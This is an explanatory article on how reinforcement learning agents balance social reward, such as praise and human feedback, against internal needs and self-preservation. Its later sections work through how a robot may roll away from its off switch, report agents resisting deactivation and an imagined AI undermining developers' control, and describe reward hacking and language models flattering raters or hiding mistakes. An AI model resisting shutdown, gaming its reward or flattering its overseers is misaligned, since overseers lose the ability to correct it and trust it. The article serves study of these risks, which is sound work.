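# Weighing social reward against self-preservation and other internal needs in reinforcement learning agents

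## Background: rewards from others and needs of one's own

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a computer program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Often a designer writes a fixed rule that produces the reward, such as the points in a video game, but people can also supply it by praising a robot or pressing a button. An agent with a body or a battery also needs to stay charged, undamaged and running, which may require different actions from those that earn praise. A robot might please someone by keeping them company until its battery dies, or keep itself charged by never leaving its charger and so neglect the person. The designer has to decide how the agent weighs social reward against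 its own needs.

### States, actions and the return

At each time step, the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, such as where the robot is, who is in the room, and how full the battery is. The agent picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. The rule may involve chance, so that a robot at half charge goes to the charger 30% of the time and keeps working the other 70%.

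This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. Similarly, a Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action.

What the agent maximises is the return, the discounted sum of rewards over time:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts; as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the agent runs indefinitely. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

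Changing only the discount factor can reverse a decision. Suppose a robot can run a quick errand for an immediate reward of 1, or a longer one for a reward of 3 that arrives four steps later. At γ = 0.9, the longer errand is worth 3 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.97, so the robot should choose it. At γ = 0.5, it is worth only 3 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.19, so the robot should choose the quick errand.

Most environments involve chance, so the agent cannot know its return in advance and has to work with averages. The value of a state is the average return from starting there and following a given policy. The value of an action in a state, usually written Q(s, a), is the average return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. Many learning methods estimate these values and then pick the action with the highest estimate. One of them, Q-learning, is the most common method in social robotics,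 according to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a survey of physical robots that learn while interacting with people.

Q-learning corrects its value estimates after each step. Suppose an agent takes an action with an estimated value of 2, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state where the best available action has an estimated value of 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the updated target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The agent moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards that target; if the fraction is a tenth, the new estimate is 2.17. Over many repetitions, a reward also changes the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it.

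Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as the component within an animal or robot that learns from reward. Everything outside that component counts as its environment, including the robot's own battery and the circuit that computes the reward. Barto therefore splits the state into an internal part, such as battery charge or blood sugar, and an external part, such as the layout of the room.

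The internal part can change behaviour without any new learning. Barto recounts a 1971 experiment in which Mollenauer trained rats to run down an alley for food. Hungry rats ran faster than fed ones. But rats that had trained hungry slowed down at once when Mollenauer tested them fed, before they could learn that the food was now less rewarding. A robot's policy can do something similar if the battery level is part of the state, because it can then specify one action at full charge and another near empty. A robot that sees only the room has to behave the same way in both cases.

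### Where the reward comes from

As Barto points out, reinforcement learning theory requires a function that turns states into numerical rewards, but it doesn't specify where those rewards come from. The same method can therefore learn from rewards with quite different sources, and those sources matter a good deal when praise conflicts with the agent's own upkeep.

A reward can come from the environment, where it depends only on the task and the physical world, or from other agents. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) combines both in a simulated five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. Each forward move reduces the learner's reward by 0.045, whether or not a caregiver is present. When present, the caregiver adds a reward of 0.4 each time the learner reaches the green square. Ignoring discounting, a trip to the square therefore yields a net gain if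 it takes at most eight forward moves, and without the caregiver it yields a net loss. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call the caregiver's contribution social reward and treat it as a single number, positive for approval and negative for punishment, which the learner adds to the environmental reward.

Social reward is a reward signal that comes from another agent's evaluation of the learner. Akalin and Loutfi distinguish explicit feedback, which a person gives deliberately through a button, a screen or a touch sensor, from implicit feedback, which the robot infers from a person's spontaneous behaviour. In one of the experiments they survey, people caressed a Sony AIBO robot to reward it and tapped it to punish it. In another, a Nao robot learned from its teacher's smiles and frowns.

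The word "evaluation" excludes some cases that look social. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot that gives nutrition advice and is rewarded according to the calories and quantity of the drink the user then picks, as measured by an electronic scale. The user's choice determines the reward, but the user may have no opinion of the robot. A Pepper robot that earned 1 for a successful handshake and −0.1 for a failed one is harder to classify, since a person who takes its hand does express a kind of acceptance. Akalin and Loutfi list both robots under task performance.

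The remaining source of reward is the agent's own condition. An internal need is an internal variable, such as energy, that the agent must keep within limits. A designer can compute a reward from it, for example by measuring how far the variable is from its target level. Several of the robots in Akalin and Loutfi's survey learn from a score of this kind, which the researchers call the robot's well-being.

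A reward for charging can reflect an internal need even though the charging station is part of the environment. Barto distinguishes rewards from reward signals. In neuroscience, a reward is an object or event, such as food, and the reward signal is what the brain produces in response. A charging station and a spoken "well done" are both rewards in this sense. Some part of the robot's hardware or software has to turn each into a number, and it makes little difference where that part is. The number is a social reward if it would change because a person changed their mind about the robot, with everything else the same, and it reflects an internal need if it would change because the battery was fuller. A designer can also build a number that depends on both.

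### Two senses of "intrinsic"

Much of the literature sorts rewards into extrinsic and intrinsic. These categories do not correspond neatly to social reward and internal needs, because "intrinsic" has two meanings, and the needs that matter here are intrinsic under only one of them.

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake and extrinsic motivation means doing it for a prize, a grade or a salary. Machine learning adopted the distinction mainly to discuss curiosity. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, uses "extrinsic" only for incentives that come from outside and relate directly to the task, and "intrinsic" for rewards that encourage exploration and similar useful behaviour. For example, an agent might earn an intrinsic reward for reaching places it has never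 visited.

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) classes hunger as internal but extrinsic. It uses Oudeyer and Kaplan's test, under which a motivation is intrinsic if an activity's interest lies in comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. Novelty meets this test because whether something is new doesn't depend on what it is, but hunger does not, because it matters that the thing is food. *What are intrinsic motivations?* (Baldassarre, 2011) makes the same distinction on biological grounds: extrinsic motivations produce learning signals from the regulation of the body, and intrinsic ones from events within the brain.

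Akalin and Loutfi report that in social robotics, "intrinsic motivation" mostly means keeping the robot's internal needs satisfied. They note one exception, a Pepper robot whose reward depended on how well it predicted eye contact, smiles and handshakes.

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review, relates the two by placing a single intrinsic objective, such as to keep moving and exploring, at the top of an animal's motivation. Thirst is then a temporary need that serves this objective, and the animal drinks so that it can go on exploring. This is one theory among several, and thirst does not count as "intrinsic" here either.

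The ambiguity matters in practice because an "intrinsically motivated" robot may be one that goes to look at something new or one that returns to recharge, and these are opposite behaviours when the battery is low. The term "internal need" covers only the need to recharge. Curiosity may well compete with that need, but it is not a variable that the agent must keep within limits to go on running.

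### One body, several signals

An agent's different sources of reward often favour the same action. A robot whose charger stands next to the person it helps can chat and charge at the same time. The rewards conflict when they favour different actions. If the person is upstairs and the charger is downstairs, the robot has to choose between chatting and charging.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* that an agent's objectives can conflict because of how its environment is laid out. Since the agent has only one body, something has to resolve the conflict before it moves. They built a simulated grid with four resources in four different places. The agent has an internal level for each resource, every level falls a little at each step, and the agent can move in only one direction at a time. If it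 stays where one resource is plentiful, it restores that level while the others run down.

Goals also conflict in engineered systems that have no simulated hunger. The 2026 review gives the example of a dishwashing robot whose designer wants it to clean many dishes per hour, break none, use little energy and make little noise. Washing faster probably increases breakage, energy use and noise, and the robot can run at only one speed at a time, so that speed has to serve all four goals.

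A smaller example makes the choice easier to see. A helper robot lives in someone's home. The person praises it when it helps, and its battery is safest when it stays at the charger. Over a day it can follow one of three routines:

| Routine | Praise | Battery safety |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | 10 | 0 |
| Always stay at the charger | 0 | 10 |
| Alternate between the two | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are illustrative totals for the whole day, and higher is better in both columns. Alternating scores 4 and 4 rather than 5 and 5 because the robot neither helps nor charges while it travels between the person and the charger.

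There are two ways to write these scores as reward. One is a vector reward, which lists a separate number for each need or objective at each time step. For the helper robot, the list has two entries, praise and battery safety, and adding up each entry over the day gives the pairs in the table.

A weighted sum multiplies each entry of a reward vector by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a scalar reward, a single number for each time step. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses positive weights that sum to 1. For example, praise and battery safety could each have a weight of 0.5.

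If each routine had a single score, the best routine would be the one with the highest score. When each has a pair of scores, some comparisons have no answer, as Hayes and colleagues explain. One routine clearly beats another only if it does at least as well on both counts and better on at least one. For example, a clumsier form of alternating that scored 3 and 3 would lose to the one in the table, regardless of how much praise is worth. None of the three routines in the table clearly beats another, because each does better than each of the others on one count and worse on the other.

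Both columns use numbers up to 10, but that does not make a point of praise worth a point of battery safety. Someone who needs help all afternoon and can plug the robot in overnight might want it to help all day. Someone who cannot lift a dead robot off the kitchen floor might want it to stay at the charger, or might prefer the robot that does a bit of both, though neither very well. Choosing among the routines requires knowing how much praise and battery safety each matter, which the scores do not show.

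## Social reward: what it tells the agent and what happens when it stops

The helper robot earns praise only when someone is home to give it. People go out, lose interest or move away, and a robot that helps to earn praise may then have no reason to keep helping. Whether it does depends on what it learned from the praise.

### When the caregiver leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner study this with a Markov decision process that includes a caregiver, whose only role is to give rewards. A variable P equals 1 in states where the caregiver is present and 0 where the caregiver is absent. The learner can always receive environmental reward, written Rₑ, but it receives social reward, Rₛ, only when P is 1. It tries to maximise the discounted sum of a utility that adds the two:

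U = Rₑ + Rₛ

They assume this sum without arguing for it. It has no weights, so a unit of praise cancels exactly one unit of environmental penalty. Their experiments do not test the sum, because the only environmental reward is a small penalty for moving, and the learner has no battery or other need that it might neglect for praise. The objections to adding signals mostly concern agents that do have such needs.

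The main experiment uses the grid described earlier, where a forward move carries a penalty of 0.045 and the caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square. The learner has 20 steps per episode and can turn on the spot without penalty, and a new grid appears after each success. The discount factor is 0.99. The learner improved to near the best possible performance when the caregiver stayed, but when the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the number of green squares the learner reached soon fell to zero.

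Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe this as unlearning, but the agent stops going to the green square because staying put has become the best policy, not because it has forgotten. Suppose the square is six forward moves away. With the caregiver present, the trip earns 0.4 − 0.27 = 0.13, ignoring discounting. With the caregiver gone, the trip loses 0.27, while turning on the spot loses nothing. A better learning algorithm would also have stopped going to the square, perhaps sooner.

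Praise can also fade gradually. Akalin and Loutfi report that human teachers give less feedback as training goes on, because they get bored or tired, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that people taper their rewards once the learner seems to have understood. A learner that maximises praise can't tell whether the praise is fading because the teacher is satisfied or because the teacher is disappointed. If the caregiver praised only half of the visits to the green square, the average reward from praise would drop from 0.4 to 0.2. A trip would then be worth making only if it took at most four forward moves, down from eight.

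### A learned substitute for praise

Children often keep up what their parents taught them long after the parents stop commenting on it. The explanation that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose is that a learner builds a model of the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver is around, and afterwards rewards itself according to that model. They call this the internalised social reward model. Its output, Rᵢ, takes the place of praise when the caregiver is absent:

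U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

The learner works for real praise when P is 1, because the last term disappears, and for the praise it predicts when P is 0, because the middle term disappears.

The model is a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the social reward for that one step. The learner stores the rewards it receives from the caregiver, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and those rewards. Since most moves earn no praise, each training batch contains a balanced mix of large and small rewards. Each time the number of stored rewards doubled, the prediction error fell about tenfold.

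With a well-trained model, the learner kept reaching the green square after the caregiver left, at the same rate as a learner that still received praise. It could also learn new things from the model alone. In a second experiment, the learner trained with the caregiver for 6,000 episodes in grids with one obstacle, then without the caregiver for another 6,000 in grids with five. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner scored it by the reward the caregiver would have given in 100 new episodes. It scored higher than a copy that stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its score did not differ significantly from that of an agent that kept receiving the caregiver's real rewards, although a comparison of ten runs could miss a modest difference.

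The model still worked with the extra obstacles because what the caregiver rewards doesn't depend on how many there are. Reaching the green square is worth 0.4 whether the grid has one obstacle or five, but a route learned with one may be useless with five. The learner can therefore keep its model of what the caregiver likes and relearn only the policy.

If the model is poor, though, the learner pursues praise that the model wrongly predicts. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained a model on a twelfth of the data and then removed the caregiver. Internal reward rose even as the learner reached fewer green squares, because it moved in loops to keep collecting the wrongly predicted praise. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its reward signal without doing what the signal was supposed to encourage.

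They also tested whether a learner could internalise helping. A green player heads for its goal, but a boulder blocks its way. The learner can move the boulder, and the caregiver rewards the learner when the green player arrives. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the ordinary learner stopped helping, while the learner with an internal model kept clearing the way in grids it had not seen before. However, this learner only predicted that the caregiver would approve when the green player reached its goal; it did not represent the green player's needs. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that can help without a caregiver because they add another agent's reward to their own.

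Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a rule from economics for deciding how long the caregiver should stay. Let B(n) be the benefit of a model trained on n social rewards, and C(n) the cost of giving them, including the caregiver's effort and the delay before the learner becomes independent. The learner is ready for the caregiver to leave when one more reward would add less to B than to C. This rule is hard to apply because the benefit depends on situations the learner hasn't met yet.

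Internalised praise can compete with an agent's own needs even when nobody is there to give it. A helper robot without an internal model of praise stops helping in an empty house, so it is free to charge. A robot with such a model still predicts praise for tidying the kitchen, so tidying continues to compete with charging. The model would predict less praise at low charge only if the state included the battery level and the owner had withheld praise when the battery was low.

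### Praise as information

A learner that stops an action when the praise stops is treating praise as a reward. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that praise works better as information about an action's value, which can be high even if the action is not rewarding in itself. Opening a jar of honey, for example, is worth doing only because it gives access to the honey.

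In one example, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get the praise, she has no reason to share when he is out of the room. But she might instead treat the praise as information and conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships, even though she has not yet seen the connection. Or she might adopt her father's preference and come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. In either of the last two cases, she no longer needs his praise to keep sharing.

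Feedback that correctly tells an agent which actions are good can still teach the wrong behaviour if the agent treats it as reward to maximise. Suppose a dog is one step from the house, where its owner wants it to go. She praises every step towards the house, including the last one, which ends the lesson, and scolds every step away. Let praise be worth 1 and a scolding −0.5. Going inside earns 1. Stepping back and forth forever earns −0.5, then 1, repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth (−0.5 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.1, so a dog that maximises its discounted reward never goes in. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle. The owner could remove it by scolding as strongly as she praises, or by praising the dog only when it enters the house.

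People who train an agent with rewards and punishments often give feedback that lets it gain reward by going in circles. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Each participant watched 24 dogs make a single move each and responded on a scale from a mild but uncomfortable shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. Participants also judged which mixtures of feedback, such as two scoldings followed by three praises, a dog would prefer to no feedback. Of the 39 participants included in the analysis, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one loop with a positive net reward. On average, a dog that walked up the path, cut back through the garden and returned to its starting point gained a net 1.20, on a scale where the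 best single response counts as 1.

The type of feedback made little difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, half could give only physical feedback, ranging from a shock to a biscuit, and half could use only words. Profitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group. So people seem to use even biscuits to mean "correct". Trainers also tend to praise more than they punish, as Akalin and Loutfi report from studies of robot training. This makes profitable loops even more likely.

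However, participants used rewards and punishments differently. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as Ho and colleagues had expected. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, perhaps to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. A learner that took every reward to mean "this was the right move" would misinterpret the second group's rewards.

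To learn from messages, an agent has to work out what the teacher is trying to teach. Ho and colleagues model this as Bayesian inference, a rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. The learner considers every policy π* that the teacher might have in mind, and after a history h of actions and feedback it computes

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here P(π*) is the probability of the policy before any feedback, and each further factor is the probability that a teacher with that policy in mind would give feedback f to action a in state s. A policy becomes more probable when it predicts the feedback better than other policies do.

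The same method can distinguish goals from the steps towards them. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a natural time to praise the helper in their boulder task is when it moves the boulder, since its job is then done. But a learner that treats this praise as a reward would conclude that moving boulders is the goal. It could put the boulder back in the way and move it again for more praise.

Suppose instead that the learner initially thinks the caregiver is equally likely to want boulders moved or to want the green player to reach its square. It expects praise with probability 0.9 for an action that serves the caregiver's goal and 0.1 for any other. Clearing the path serves both possible goals, so praise for it leaves the odds even. Then the learner moves a boulder that is in nobody's way and gets no praise. The probability of getting no praise was 0.9 if the goal is to help the green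 player and 0.1 if it is to move boulders, so the learner is now 90% sure that the goal is to help.

Whether praise is a reward in itself or only information about what a person wants matters for an agent that has to balance praise against its own needs. A robot that leaves to charge gives up reward in the first case. In the second, it loses nothing by missing some praise, because it already knows what the person wants, but it still needs a reason to care. The daughter who shares because it brings friends is pursuing something she already wanted. If she comes to value sharing for its own sake, she has a new reward to weigh against her old ones. Ho and colleagues warn that an animal that can redefine its own rewards may stop wanting what keeps it alive. They suggest that evolution could still favour this ability where the teacher is a good guide, such as a parent or a visibly healthy adult.

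The evidence for praise as information comes largely from studies of teachers. *Punishment*, by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, found that people expect a punishment that sends a message without causing the offender any loss to work as well as one that causes a loss. Learners may not respond as people expect. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* defends the older view that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment. Both views could be true of the same smile if the parent means it as a message and the child simply enjoys it.

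### Combining human feedback with a task reward

Engineers ran into the same problem when they trained agents with rewards supplied by people. MacGlashan (2017) notes that standard reinforcement learning algorithms had had only limited success with such rewards. An early solution was TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", which lets people without programming skills train an agent by signalling approval and disapproval. A TAMER agent learns to predict the person's feedback and picks the action for which it predicts the most approval. It doesn't add up feedback over future steps, so it gains nothing by going in loops. The dog in the earlier example would go inside, because it would predict feedback of 1 for that and −0.5 for stepping back.

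An agent that relies entirely on feedback can't do better than its trainer's judgement, and many tasks also have their own reward, such as points in a game. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) had a person train the agent first, then had it learn from the task reward as well, a method they call TAMER+RL. Agents trained this way performed better in the end and earned more reward while learning than agents trained on either human feedback or task reward alone. Knox and Stone (2012) extended the method to agents that receive both signals at the same time in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*.

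A designer can combine predicted feedback with the task reward in several ways. The most obvious is to add the two at each step, as in U = Rₑ + Rₛ, but this changes the agent's goal and brings the loops back. Another method, action biasing, leaves the task reward alone and adds the predicted feedback only when the agent chooses an action. Suppose a robot has learned that going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 4, while it predicts feedback of −1 for left and +1 for right. With a weight of 1 on the feedback, the totals are 4 and 5, so it goes right. If the designer later lowers the weight to 0.2, the totals are 4.8 and 4.2, so it goes left. A third method, control sharing, has the robot follow the predicted feedback some of the time and its own estimates the rest.

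Action biasing and control sharing use praise as advice about how to earn the task reward, which alone defines success. If that reward were for a full battery, a person's praise could help the robot find its charger sooner. But once the designer had phased out the feedback, the robot would have no reason to leave the charger to keep that person company. These methods avoid a conflict between praise and the robot's own needs because they give praise no value of its own.

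They also assume that the robot can detect when someone approves. *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) proposes computing a social reward from the emotions that software detects in people's faces and voices. Kingsford tested the formula on 437 ten-second video clips, which people had labelled by how desirable it would be for a robot to have caused the scene. The computed reward correlated with those labels at 0.491, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The largest errors came from neutral scenes, because the software often mistook excitement for fear or anger. A robot that learned from this signal might start to avoid lively conversations.

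### Ratings and approval-seeking in language models

The most widely used systems that learn from people's approval are language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters choose the better of two answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare the raters to their caregiver and the reward model to their learner's internal reward model.

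The comparison with chatbots no longer holds when the praise stops. The learner keeps learning after the caregiver has left, so it needs a substitute for praise. A chatbot normally doesn't update itself on each conversation, so it stays polite even if no user ever thanks it. A language model in training is more like the looping learner when it finds answers that the reward model overrates. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would predict only what raters like, so the language model could still raise its score by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

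Approval-seeking is harder to catch when it takes several steps. Suppose an AI assistant first chooses its sources and then writes a report for someone to rate. A dubious source that supports what the reader already believes leads to a rating of 10, and a sound one leads to a rating of 8. An assistant that maximises its return picks the dubious source, even if the reader would have objected to that choice.

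In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses a method meant to prevent this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). A person judges whether each action seems a good idea overall, and training makes the AI maximise only that immediate judgement. In the example, the person might give the dubious source a 2 and the sound one a 7. The assistant then chooses the sound source, because the final rating doesn't affect how it learns to choose sources. It still seeks approval, but it gains nothing by setting up later approval. The method's weakness is that it depends on the person's foresight. If they can't see why an unusual step is a good one, the AI won't learn to take it.

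### Approval as a motive of its own

Under MONA and TAMER, an agent seeks approval only from the next judgement. People seem to seek it well beyond that. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a reinforcement learner, calls the source of this desire "approval reward". In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) says the human brain produces this reward when a friend or someone we admire feels good about us, and produces it more faintly when we merely imagine that they would. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when putting on a pair, even alone at home. Byrnes thinks people may seek this imagined approval thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

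A planner with no drive for approval could still seek it when it was useful and ignore it when it wasn't. In an online discussion of why approval reward evolved, one commenter argues that this would serve selfish ends at least as well as having the drive. But people want approval for its own sake, much as they are curious without calculating what curiosity will bring them.

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes considers someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", which would not stop it from breaking them out of sight. He argues that human approval reward differs because it responds to what a person is thinking as well as to what others see, so a plan to cheat in secret feels bad while the person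 is still making it.

The internal model in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner falls between these two cases. It supplies reward only when the caregiver is absent, so the learner can be rewarded without being noticed. But it scores only states and actions, not thoughts.

Approval reward has limits even in people. Byrnes thinks it discourages misbehaviour that nobody will discover, but perhaps only slightly. People can also escape disapproval without behaving better, for example by avoiding their critics or finding friends who approve of what they already do. The drive that makes people want to help also makes them claim credit, dodge blame and flatter. His account rests mostly on everyday observation and on groups of brain cells that he believes exist but that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified.

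Byrnes argues that language models already show some behaviour typical of approval reward because they learn to imitate people who have it, though he offers no measurements. Other reinforcement learning agents would have it only if programmers built it in, and he writes that nobody yet knows how to do that. In the comments on the post, he says he has "strong concerns" about whether it would work in an AI with human-level general abilities, but he has no proof that it would fail.

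An AI that wanted approval for its own sake might want other things as well. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an imagined AI that wants reward, approval and its own continued existence, and sometimes undermines its developers' control to get more of them.

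## Self-preservation: rewarded directly, implied by other rewards, or learned from data

A helper robot that returns to its charger before the battery runs out is preserving itself, but the behaviour alone doesn't reveal the reason. Its designer may have rewarded it for staying on. It may earn praise that it can collect only while it is running. Or a language model may be steering it, and language models learn from human writing, in which people generally try to stay alive. Self-preservation here means any behaviour that keeps the agent intact and running, so it covers all of these cases. They differ in what would make the behaviour go away:

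| Source of self-preservation | Example | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for staying on | The robot earns 0.2 for every step on which its battery isn't empty | Removing that reward |
| Other rewards | The robot earns praise, but only while it is running | Removing the praise, or making each step cost more than it earns |
| Human text | The robot's language model has learned how people write about danger | Changing the training text, or the role the model is playing |

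### A reward for staying on

The simplest way to make a robot look after itself is to reward it for each step it stays running. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.2 per step adds up to a discounted total of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 if the robot runs indefinitely. This reward reflects an internal need because it depends on the robot's own battery. It is easiest to recognise in an empty house, where the robot will keep itself charged even though it has no work to do and no people to please.

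A designer can instead give the robot a single penalty when it shuts down. Suppose this penalty is 5, and the robot also loses 0.1 per step while running, for wear on the motors. With a discount factor of 0.9, running forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, which is better than −5, so the robot keeps running. If a fault raised the loss to 1 per step, running forever would be worth −10, and the robot would shut down despite the penalty.

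### Shutdown as a loss of other rewards

Now suppose the designer gives no reward for staying on and no penalty for shutting down. Shutdown is permanent and worth 0, because no rewards follow it. Running still costs 0.1 per step, so it is worth −1, and the robot does better by stopping. Then someone starts to praise it:

| Praise per step | Net reward per step | Value of running forever | What the robot prefers |
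|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −1 | To stop |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | To keep running |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | To keep running |

Praise of 0.3 has the same effect as the reward for staying on, although nobody intended this. Doubling the praise to 0.6 more than doubles what the robot stands to lose, from 2 to 5.

The robot may also put up with disapproval to avoid shutdown. Suppose praise gives it a reward of 0.3 per step, and its owner reaches for the off switch. If it rolls away, she scolds it, a penalty of 1, and then goes back to praising it. Rolling away is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, more than the 0 it gets from being shut down, so it rolls away. The penalty would have to exceed 1.8 to prevent this. If she instead kept the penalty at 1 but never praised the robot again, rolling away would be worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and the robot would let her switch it off.

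So a designer can't weigh praise and self-preservation separately. If the designer adds a reward of 0.2 for staying on to praise of 0.3, running becomes worth 4, and half of that comes from the praise minus the running cost. Lowering the weight on praise would make the robot both less helpful and less careful to protect itself. The praise doesn't have to come from a person. A robot with an internal model of praise, like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner, would still expect 0.3 per step after its owner moved out, so it would still avoid shutdown.

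This is a small case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all try to keep running because that helps them achieve those goals. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) uses this idea to explain why AI agents resisted deactivation in experiments, and argues that the agents have no survival instinct. By the arithmetic above, an agent has this reason to keep running only if it expects to gain from continuing. For example, a robot that loses 0.1 at every step achieves its goal best by stopping.

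### Why the sign of the reward matters

If an agent can never stop, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to the return of every policy. But an agent that shuts down no longer collects the extra 1, so the addition makes shutdown less rewarding relative to continuing.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and that no real computer could run. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, for example, the agent has a 5%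 chance of dying at that step.

They then show that an agent maximising its expected reward treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. The reward is 0 because a dead agent has no further rewards to add up, so no designer has to choose that value.

Two theorems show how the sign of the rewards affects an agent that knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action is worth more than 0. It takes such an action whenever one is available if rewards are always negative. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

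These theorems cover only death that is certain and immediate, and only rewards that all fall on one side of zero. The helper robot receives both praise and penalties for running, so whether it prefers to stay on depends on whether the total is positive. A designer can also avoid the reversal by giving shutdown an explicit reward and shifting it by the same amount as the others. If every reward drops by 1, including the one assigned to each step after shutdown, the agent's preferences stay the same. Martin and colleagues also caution that agents running on real computers may behave differently from AIXI.

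Another problem for an agent that has to learn about its environment is that it can't learn from its own death. Suppose a robot considers it equally likely that a staircase is safe or that each descent has a 10% chance of destroying the robot. After ten descents without a fall, it puts the probability that the stairs are safe at 1/(1 + 0.9¹⁰), or about 74%. After thirty, the probability is about 96%. Only a fall could show that the stairs are dangerous, but the fall would destroy the robot before it could learn this.

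Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, on the course of action it follows, shrinks towards zero even if the true risk does not. It may still expect to die if it jumps off a cliff, as long as it has never jumped. An agent with a strong incentive to preserve itself can therefore still come to underestimate the risks it has survived.

### Agents that avoid finishing

The end of a training episode stops the rewards, as a shutdown would. An agent that expects more praise may therefore avoid finishing its task, like the dog that got more reward by stepping back and forth outside the house than by going in.

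Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested this by having people train a simulated robot to cross a small grid, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1. The robot learned to predict these rewards and planned ahead to collect as much reward as it could. About 87% of trainers gave feedback that let it earn net positive reward by going in circles. The robot did best at low discount factors, which gave future reward little weight, and its performance fell sharply as the discount factor approached 1.

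They then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start, where it could keep earning rewards, instead of ending the episode. Performance was now generally high at every discount factor below 1. This is good evidence that the robot had been avoiding the end of its rewards rather than the goal itself. The result also suggests that the helper robot would have less reason to resist a nightly shutdown if it counted the next day's praise as part of the same return.

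The same thing can happen when an agent learns by imitation. In one common method, a second neural network estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than the agent. Researchers turn this into a reward, often either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. Both rise as the agent acts more like the expert. At D = 0.5, they are about 0.69 and −0.69.

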